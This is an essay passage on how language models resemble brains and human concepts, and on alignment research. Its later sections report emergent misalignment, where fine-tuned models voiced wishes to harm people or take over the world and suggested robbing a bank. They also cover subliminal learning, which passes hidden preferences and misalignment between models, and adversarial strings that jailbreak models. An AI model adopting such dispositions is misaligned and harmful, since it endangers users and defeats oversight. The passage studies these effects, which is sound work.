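These results weaken the evidence from the most cited study, but Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three sets of recordings. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found only one that had split the text at random. Studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that predict words better also fit the brain better. A word's position may also be a proxy for how much meaning has built up, because activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as its meaning develops.

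A fit that comes from GloVe is still a real similarity in meaning, because GloVe puts words with related meanings close together. But GloVe doesn't process words in context, which is most of what a language model does. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Models predicted brain activity in all three languages, but neither how surprising the words were nor how far the model compressed its information could explain which layers fitted best. The paper therefore concludes that the fit is robust but less informative about shared mechanisms than researchers had assumed.

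Some evidence suggests that the match goes beyond single words. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* compared brain responses to pictures with a language model's states for captions of those pictures. The state for a whole caption matched the brain better than the average of the states for its separate words, so the relations between the words mattered. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models and brains go through similar stages in a similar order. They compared 17 models with the brain signals of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook, and concluded that size and context move models toward the brain's sequence of computations. A shared order of stages is better evidence about process than a single score, but it doesn't show what happens at each stage.

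### Do different models arrive at the same representation?

A second way to compare two systems needs no fitted weights. Take a set of items, such as pictures with captions, and give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model. For each item, list the *k* others whose internal states are closest to it in each model, and count how many appear on both lists:

agreement = items on both lists / *k*

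Suppose *k* is 3. If the nearest neighbours of "cat" are dog, rabbit and fox in one model and dog, fox and cushion in the other, the agreement for "cat" is 2/3. The overall score is the average agreement across all items. With 1,000 items and *k* = 10, two unrelated models would score about 1%, since each list covers 10 of the 999 other items.

Huh and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal states to support the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training data or type of input. They reason that photographs and sentences are both produced by the same world, so any system that learns either well enough will come to represent what lies behind them. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, extends the hypothesis to people. If brains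 also represent that underlying reality, then larger models, and models trained on images as well as text, should fit brain recordings better.

The evidence for convergence has since narrowed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making a network deeper or wider can raise its similarity scores without any real increase in similarity. Depth can do this by adding more comparisons. If a researcher reports the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of another, two 48-layer networks give 2,304 chances of a good match.

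Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items in one model, so that its state for "cat" might be paired with the other model's state for "bridge". Shuffling destroys any real correspondence, so they compared each real score with the shuffled scores, which are what two models of that size would get by chance. After this correction, the convergence mostly disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. The overlap in which items are neighbours remained, including between models trained on different kinds of input.

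Models' agreement about which items are neighbours does not extend to the distances between them. Two models can both rank "dog" as the nearest neighbour of "cat" and "fox" as the second nearest, while one puts "fox" almost as close as "dog" and the other puts it far away. Gröger and colleagues revised the Platonic representation hypothesis to say that models converge on shared neighbours, and they call this version the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that survived the correction differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local agreement and global disagreement is not yet fully explained.

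### Do people and models group things alike?

Neighbours matter for the claim about shared concepts because a concept partly depends on which things belong together. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million judgments from models about triplets drawn from 1,854 natural objects. For each judgment, a model saw three objects, such as a hammer, a saw and a peach, and picked the one that fit least. Over a billion triplets are possible, so the researchers used a program to find a small number of dimensions that could reproduce the pattern of choices.

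The program found 66 dimensions that people could interpret. The dimensions also matched activity in brain regions that respond selectively to categories such as faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that models trained on images as well as text agreed better with people's choices. Du and colleagues describe the representations as similar to human ones in fundamental ways but not identical.

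Training on images seems to help models most where text is least informative. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. The models matched people well on dimensions such as emotion, but less well on sensory and movement dimensions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its visual training. The models are now old, but the pattern fits the later result.

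Models and people differ more in how they organise categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used data from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how good an example each of 1,049 items was of its category. People consider an orange a more typical fruit than a squash, for example. The researchers took the vectors for these words from more than 40 models and used a program to sort them into as many groups as there were human categories.

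All the models recovered the human categories better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' word vectors before any processing scored about 0.45 on average, and the best layer of each model reached about 0.55. Model size mattered little. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, scored 0.60, and GloVe did about as well as many current models.

The models did much worse on typicality. If they organised categories as people do, their vectors for typical birds such as "robin" would be closer to the vector for "bird" than their vectors for less typical birds. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2, so it explained less than 4% of the variation in the ratings. A model could therefore put roughly the same members in a category as people do but capture little of how people organise them within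 it. This matters for belief bias, for example, because how plausible something seems may depend on how typical it is.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts more than people do. They score a set of groups by

cost = complexity + β × distortion

where complexity is the number of bits needed to say which group an item belongs to, distortion is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group, and β sets the balance between the two. Eight items in two equal groups have a complexity of 1 bit. The models' groups had lower costs than the human ones, which the researchers read as human concepts keeping more nuance at the expense of efficiency. However, the program that formed the models' groups looks for compact groups, and compactness is part of what the cost rewards, so some of the advantage may come from the method. The typicality result does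 not have this problem.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that the layer, the tokenization and the way of representing a category can each change such results materially. For example, one could represent "bird" by the vector for the word or by the average of the vectors for many birds, and neither is obviously closer to what a person has in mind.

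### How the errors can differ when the representations match

Suppose a person and a machine each know four animals and represent each animal with two numbers. The person stores its size and its danger, while the machine stores the sum and difference of those two numbers. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Animal | Person: size, danger | Machine: size + danger, size − danger |
|---|---|---|
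| Wasp | 1, 4 | 5, −3 |
| Dog | 4, 5 | 9, −1 |
| Sheep | 5, 1 | 6, 4 |
| Bear | 7, 9 | 16, −2 |

A linear map turns the machine's numbers into the person's exactly, since danger is half of the first number minus half of the second. A map fitted on three of the animals would predict the fourth perfectly. The comparison of neighbours is also perfect, because every distance between two animals is √2 times as large in the machine as in the person, so the order of the neighbours is the same.

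Suppose the person and the machine are both asked which of two animals is more dangerous. The person compares the danger scores. The machine might calculate those scores correctly but then add 2 to whichever animal is labeled A. A different machine with the same stored numbers might skip the calculation and choose the animal with the larger first number, which mixes size with danger.

| Question | Person | Machine with a pull toward A | Machine that goes by its first number |
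|---|---|---|---|
| A wasp, B dog | Dog | Wasp | Dog |
| A dog, B wasp | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| A wasp, B sheep | Wasp | Wasp | Sheep |
| A sheep, B wasp | Wasp | Wasp | Sheep |

The machine biased toward answering A errs only when two animals are close in danger and the less dangerous one is labeled A. Real models similarly change their answers mostly when two options are close. The other machine ranks sheep as more dangerous than wasps whichever is listed first. Its error resembles belief bias, although its stored information is complete.

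A linear map finds information in a network whether or not the network uses it to answer. The CogBattery models' stated confidence mostly did not reflect their internal probabilities, and the older models that Dentella and colleagues tested were better at ranking sentences by grammaticality than at judging them. An internal comparison would have made these models look more like people than their answers did.

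The comparison also leaves out the stages where many quirks arise. Before fitting the map, researchers reduce the states for a sentence's tokens to a single list of numbers by adding them, averaging them or keeping only the last. "Strawberry" therefore contributes in much the same way whether the tokenizer split it into two pieces or five, and the comparison reveals little about whether the model can count its letters. The people who read the passages in the scanner also did not have to press a button or answer anything. Their recordings contain no choice among labelled options, so a model's bias toward option A could not lower its score.

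Models and brains can also store similar content differently. For example, models seem to store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries. A brain comparison that uses sentences about Tom Cruise's mother would find a good match for the forward version without testing whether the model could identify him from her name.

Finally, the match is only partial. In the passage experiments, GPT-2 XL explained 3% to 4% of the variation in brain activity. Even if most of the rest is noise, such a small share could come mostly from the general topic and the words used, while a bias depends on how a system handles one particular comparison. *Back to the Feature* argues that a single score doesn't show which of a model's internal dimensions produce the fit. Two models with the same score could match the brain through different dimensions, and those dimensions may not be the ones that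 determine the models' answers.

### What a likeness inside can add to behaviour

Internal comparisons can show whether a system has the information needed for a correct answer, which behaviour alone leaves open. If a model gets a question about birds wrong but its internal states group birds together, the error probably lies in how it uses the category or gives its answer. If its states do not group birds together, the error starts earlier. Du and colleagues' dimensions and the agreement about neighbours are therefore evidence that models acquire something like human categories. This evidence is more relevant to the claim about concepts than to the claim about processes.

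The source of the likeness is less clear. GloVe only learns which words occur near each other, yet it recovered the human categories about as well as many modern networks. People wrote the text, and their categories shaped which words occur together, so a model could learn the categories from our writing without working them out from the world. Shared biases are hard to interpret for the same reason. This problem affects agreement between image models and language models less, although people also choose what to photograph and write the captions.

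A high brain score is weak evidence for a shared process because a system with a different process could easily get one. Word vectors that ignore context and a network with random weights both fitted the recordings to some extent, so a high score can raise the odds of a shared process only slightly unless researchers first remove what such simple systems explain. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers a related explanation, that models that predict words may fit the brain because they learn features useful for many purposes, even if the brain itself does not work by prediction.

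*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. Their linguistic competence fell, especially in meaning and syntax, and the paper concludes that alignment with the brain is necessary for that competence. A more cautious interpretation is that brain activity during reading reflects what words mean and how they combine, so training a model to lose the match also removes some of that information. Either way, the result suggests that what the model shares with the brain matters for its behaviour, which a correlation between model and brain representations could not have established.

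Nobody seems to have run the corresponding experiment on a quirk. Researchers could take a model that strongly favors answer A, fine-tune it on questions with shuffled answer letters until the bias disappeared, and measure its brain fit before and after. If the fit did not change, the letter bias and the likeness to the brain would be separate properties of the same network, as in the example of the wasp and the dog. If the fit improved, the bias would have been affecting the representations that models and people seem to share. The same test on the reversal curse would be more informative, because that failure concerns what the network has stored.

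## Do these quirks bear on a model's concepts and values?

Alignment by default is the hope that a model trained on human text will also learn human values. That hope depends on the model having concepts like ours, so a quirk that distorts those concepts would count against it, but one that only garbles the model's answer might not.

### What alignment by default assumes

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020) and gave it about a 10% chance of working. He began with a reason for doubt. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about their values and could predict their behavior. But nobody could use it to make a machine pursue those values, because nothing in it marks which arrangements of molecules are the values. The simulation lacks what Wentworth calls a simple embedding of the values, which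 a network would have if, for example, a single direction in its internal state corresponded to them.

Yet networks trained only to predict often have a simple embedding of trees. Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever about an object makes a difference far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no detectable difference across a field, but its height might. A system that cannot keep track of every molecule does best to keep the summary. His natural abstraction hypothesis, stated in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), is that such summaries are much smaller than the things they summarise, that they are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones.

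Wentworth thinks that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, and he gives a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction will end up with a simple embedding of human values. Later training would then have to get the network to use that embedding. Ratings of a model's replies only approximate what people value, since raters can be mistaken or flattered. Using the embedding may be the easiest way for the network to get good ratings, but with enough clean data it could do better by modelling the raters, mistakes included. The ratings therefore have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how the raters work, and Wentworth is not sure that any data meet both conditions. He gives this step a 10% to 20% chance of working, so the chance that both steps work is 7% to 14%.

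Wentworth's argument does not rely on human-like biases. Someone could add them as evidence for its first step, arguing that a model that makes the same errors as people probably has similar concepts. But even if the first step were certain, the overall chance would rise only to between 10% and 20%. Shared biases are also poor evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about learners in general, because a language model learns from text that already contains our concepts. The agreement between image models and language models about which things are similar is more relevant to that hypothesis.

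For the second step, a shared bias may even be a bad sign. Suppose people tend to rate confident replies above careful ones, and a model trained on their ratings becomes overconfident. The model has become more like people by learning the raters' errors, which is the outcome Wentworth wanted the noise to prevent. If Bini and colleagues are right that training on human judgments made advanced models' preferences more human-like, some of that likeness may have arisen this way.

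### Where each quirk arises

Quirks can enter when a model reads its input, retrieves a fact, chooses an answer or judges what something is worth.

| Where it arises | Quirks | What seems to stay intact |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the input | Miscounted letters, reactions to typos and trailing spaces | The meaning of the word, once the network has recovered it |
| Retrieving a fact | The reversal curse | The fact in its original direction, and the ability to reverse it in a prompt |
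| Choosing an answer | Position bias, label bias, the pull toward "no" | The model's ranking of the options, which averaging over formats recovers |
| Judging worth | Higher scores for work labelled as its own, preference for inaction | Unclear, because the judgment itself changes |

Quirks in how a model reads text and chooses answers mostly don't affect its concepts. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" can still describe the fruit, and Phi-3-mini gave heat a high probability as the answer to the radiator question even when it chose another option. In the terms of the earlier worked example, an error that comes only from the encoding has a likelihood ratio near 1.

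Retrieval is a harder case. Part of having the concept of a mother is knowing that if Mary is Tom's mother, Tom is Mary's child. But the small networks that Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained learned how "father" and "son" are related, even though they could recall facts about particular families in only one direction. Their concept of a father therefore seems to have been sound.

When a model judges worth, its biases are hard to separate from its values. One judge gave the same story elements a higher score when they were labeled "your own." It may have had a normal concept of originality and applied it unfairly, as people do with their friends' work. A preference for inaction is even harder to classify, because the model may be biased or may have learned a moral view that not everyone shares.

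Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, make a similar division in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think of a chatbot as a character that a network writes. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the boiling point, or may have been using the number for another purpose, such as a coded message. Only the last would show that the author was not really trying to write the character. The researchers attribute the mistakes about "strawberry" and 9.11 to the network's limits, as with the author who did not know the boiling point.

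Marks and colleagues extend this explanation to contradictions. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered "no", and then corrected itself. They guess that the network predicts the assistant will be knowledgeable and will also answer "no" to questions that look like tricks. They proposed this after seeing the result, so it would be more convincing if they had predicted that the contradictions would stop when the prompt made clear that there was no trick, and had then tested that prediction.

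### Values have to pass through choices

Even if a model's concepts are intact, its values affect the world only through what it does, and the same biases affect its choices. For example, a hospital might use an assistant to manage prescriptions, with a program that acts on its one-word answers. A researcher can average a model's answers over many forms of a question, but the program would act on a single answer. If the assistant had Claude Sonnet 4.5's pull toward "no", the stable stance that Huang found beneath such answers would not help a patient whose case the program raised only once.

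This is a good objection to anyone who is reassured by a model's concepts alone. Still, a quirk in how a model chooses is a different kind of danger from a bad value. The letter beside an option has nothing to do with what is at stake, so the resulting mistakes do not consistently favor any goal. They are also most common when the model barely prefers one option, and asking the question again with the options swapped will expose many of them. That check would miss bad values, because the model would give the same bad answer both times.

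The exception is when someone exploits the quirk. Marks and colleagues describe nonsense strings that make models comply with harmful requests, which were found in 2023 by searching through a network's weights. They think such strings corrupt the network's portrayal of the assistant rather than reveal a hidden willingness to help. They may be right, but the resulting instructions can do the same harm either way.

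### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

A model could represent human values perfectly and still not act on them, which people who write about AI risk describe as "the genie knows but doesn't care." Wentworth's molecular simulation is an extreme case, since it would predict what people want without pursuing anything. A more familiar case is a confidence trickster, who needs to understand trust very well to abuse it.

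Most of the evidence for shared concepts, such as the match with brain activity, concerns only what models represent. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that having the concepts still matters, because pretraining gives a model some understanding of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, and later training can build on these human concepts. The essay accepts that a system can have these concepts without being motivated by them. The clearest evidence of this is an experiment in which a little extra training changed how a model behaved in general.

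### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with replies that contained undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The team called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions the team had picked out as interesting, and 6% on 48 questions it had registered in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. The educational code was just as flawed, so the model's conduct must have changed because of what the flaws implied in context.

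Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers then used a program to split the model's internal state into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active. One they called the "toxic persona" had the strongest influence. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the source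 of similar features in four other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The model's concept of harm probably did not change much in these experiments. GPT-4o already had the feature before the extra training, presumably because it had read about bad people, and Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of the insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. But a few thousand training examples changed which of its concepts governed its behaviour. Adding accounts of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text does not seem to prevent this. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including one pretrained with these extra accounts.

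The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 models with public weights became misaligned in both of their runs. Models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, and in five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping training early prevented it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Larger models were more susceptible in their tests, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight models and thirteen sets of training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers then found that the cure depended largely on the lengths of the replies. The 200 examples that cured GPT-4o may need to be checked for the same problem.

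Researchers also disagree about the cause. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the model has not taken on an evil character but has generalised from its training data in a predictable way. For each of 822 test questions, they measured how far the original model's internal state was from its average state on the harmful training data, using

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

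They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for evil from 0 to 100. Questions further from the training data got less evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. The correlation probably looks stronger than it is, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer that gave the best result. But the original models showed almost no correlation, so the pattern must come from the training.

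When Li and colleagues merely instructed a model to be evil, distance made no difference. They take this to refute the persona explanation. The result does show that fine-tuning is unlike telling a model to play a villain, but fine-tuning could still bring out a villain more strongly in situations that resemble the training data. That would fit both their results and those of Wang and colleagues.

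People make a similar inference, though perhaps mainly about others. If you discovered that a colleague was secretly putting security holes in the company's software, you would also trust him less with money. Marks and colleagues think that training works in the same way. The network treats a reply with hidden flaws as evidence that the assistant is malicious, and then writes the assistant accordingly. They compare the educational version to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which does not teach the child to bully. On this account, a model's judgment about what kind of character would write such a reply causes what the character does next. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, describes a milder human version, but a programmer who spends a month writing careless code does not usually become malicious.

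### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is harder to match with a human counterpart. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the design as follows.

1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and throw away any reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
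3. They fine-tune a second copy of the same original model, the student, on these lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training on 25,800 lists, one student model answered "cat" 87% of the time. Student models also mention their animal in answers to everyday requests. Misalignment can pass between models in a similar way, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of the original work.

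The 87% comes from training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how far fine-tuning can change a network. At rank 1, the tightest setting, every row in a table of weight changes must be a multiple of a single list of numbers. When Feng and colleagues let all the weights change, the student named cats only 3% of the time. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect is a by-product of this method, strongest at intermediate ranks and absent without it. Feng and colleagues think that result came from using unsuitable learning rates. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With far more data, it appeared even when all the weights could change. They suggest that tight limits favour simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats may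 be a simple way to reproduce thousands of small oddities in the lists.

Either way, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, using the standard hidden instruction that tells the model it is Qwen. The trained model's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when the test included that instruction and 12.9% when it did not, which is not far above the 8.9% for a model without this training. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method worked clearly in only one of four models and did not pass on a more complicated idea, that AI is superior to humans.

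*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometrical account of how numbers could carry a preference. Suppose that a network has only two weights, that the original model sits at (0, 0), and that a version of it that loves cats sits at (3, 4), which is 5 units away. Training on the cat lover's numbers moves the student a short way, say to (1, 0). The student is now √20, or about 4.5 units, from the cat lover. In general, if *d* is the student's move and *t* is the move that would produce the cat lover,

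change in squared distance = |*d*|² − 2 *d*·*t*

where *d*·*t* is positive when the two moves point partly the same way. A small enough move of that kind always brings the student closer. This also explains why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights, since otherwise the same move would lead somewhere else. The account fits the experiment only roughly, because an instruction created the teacher's love of cats and its weights never moved.

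One can also see the lists as evidence about the model that wrote them, since on average a model told to love cats is slightly more likely to produce them. If each list were just 0.1% more likely, 25,800 of them would together favour a cat-loving source by more than 100 billion to one (1.001^25,800). Fine-tuning clearly does not follow this calculation exactly, or the student whose weights could change freely would have learned the preference too. But the calculation shows how traces that no reader could notice might matter in bulk. The student's change would then still be an inference about character, though from evidence that means nothing to a person.

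Nobody would expect to become fond of cats by copying out a cat lover's lists of random numbers, so on present evidence this quirk is one that people do not show. Phantom transfer, a related effect that Feng and colleagues also studied, is more familiar. A teacher told to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests, and researchers remove every answer that seems to refer to it. A student trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference, even when it starts from a different model from the teacher's. Later work found that readers could often detect faint traces of the attitude in those answers, and people also absorb attitudes from the tone of what they read.

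These two effects concern values more directly than any quirk in the table. The number lists give no reason to like cats, yet a model trained on them comes to prefer cats. If more serious dispositions can change in this way, a model's agreement with us today is limited evidence about how it will behave after its next round of training, even if its concepts are very similar to ours.

### Alien minds or human-like characters?

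Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that the resemblance between chatbots and people is superficial. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a bar will say. Learning this would not make her drunk, and being drunk would make her worse at the job. People can predict an angry friend by becoming a little angry themselves, because their brains are alike, but a network starts out unlike any of the people it has to predict. So although a chatbot may sound kind, they think "what lies behind the mask is something unknown" and not very human. A partial resemblance would not reassure them either. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement, argues that "a handful of humanlike drives does not add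 up to human-friendly outcomes."

Marks and colleagues agree that the network is not a person, but they think users mostly deal with a character it writes, the Assistant, and that "it is nevertheless reasonable to anthropomorphize the Assistant". They think pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one. They are unsure how complete this account is. The possibilities range from a network that has its own goals and uses the character as a disguise to one that runs the character like an operating system and has no goals of its own.

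There is some evidence on whether a model has preferences outside the assistant character it plays. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a pretrained model would. In another test, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it avoids, such as helping to poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model made the coin land on the preferred side 88% of the time and on the other 1% of the time. The pretrained version usually gave the two sides about equal chances. The assistant's preferences thus affected text the model was writing as the user, which is some evidence against the pure operating-system view, though most decent people would share the preference in question.

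Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour extremely unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their view. They often attribute odd behaviour to the network's limits, which makes their view harder to refute but also implies that such behaviour should fade as networks improve. Letter-counting errors mostly have faded. The yes-no biases that Huang measured have not faded consistently, which is mild evidence against the view. Stronger evidence would be a model that pursued, across many unrelated situations, an aim that no character in its training text would have.

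It is less clear what evidence would count against Yudkowsky and Soares. They write that if a company trained a model on only the kindest things people have said, the result might move them to tears, but "It wouldn't be real." On this view, no amount of good behaviour could be evidence against them, and their main concern is with superintelligent systems that do not yet exist. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that such claims can't be disproved, though they have a stake in the matter because critics say their own company's work is dangerous.

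However, if a network only portrays a state such as drunkenness or panic, as an actress does, the state should not impair the network's own work. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing a Pokémon game, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. This does not settle the question, because a difficult position could cause both the panic and the mistakes, and a good portrayal of a panicking player would include bad moves. A better test would be to give the network a second task in the middle of the game, such as predicting the next line of an unrelated document, and see whether it did that worse too.
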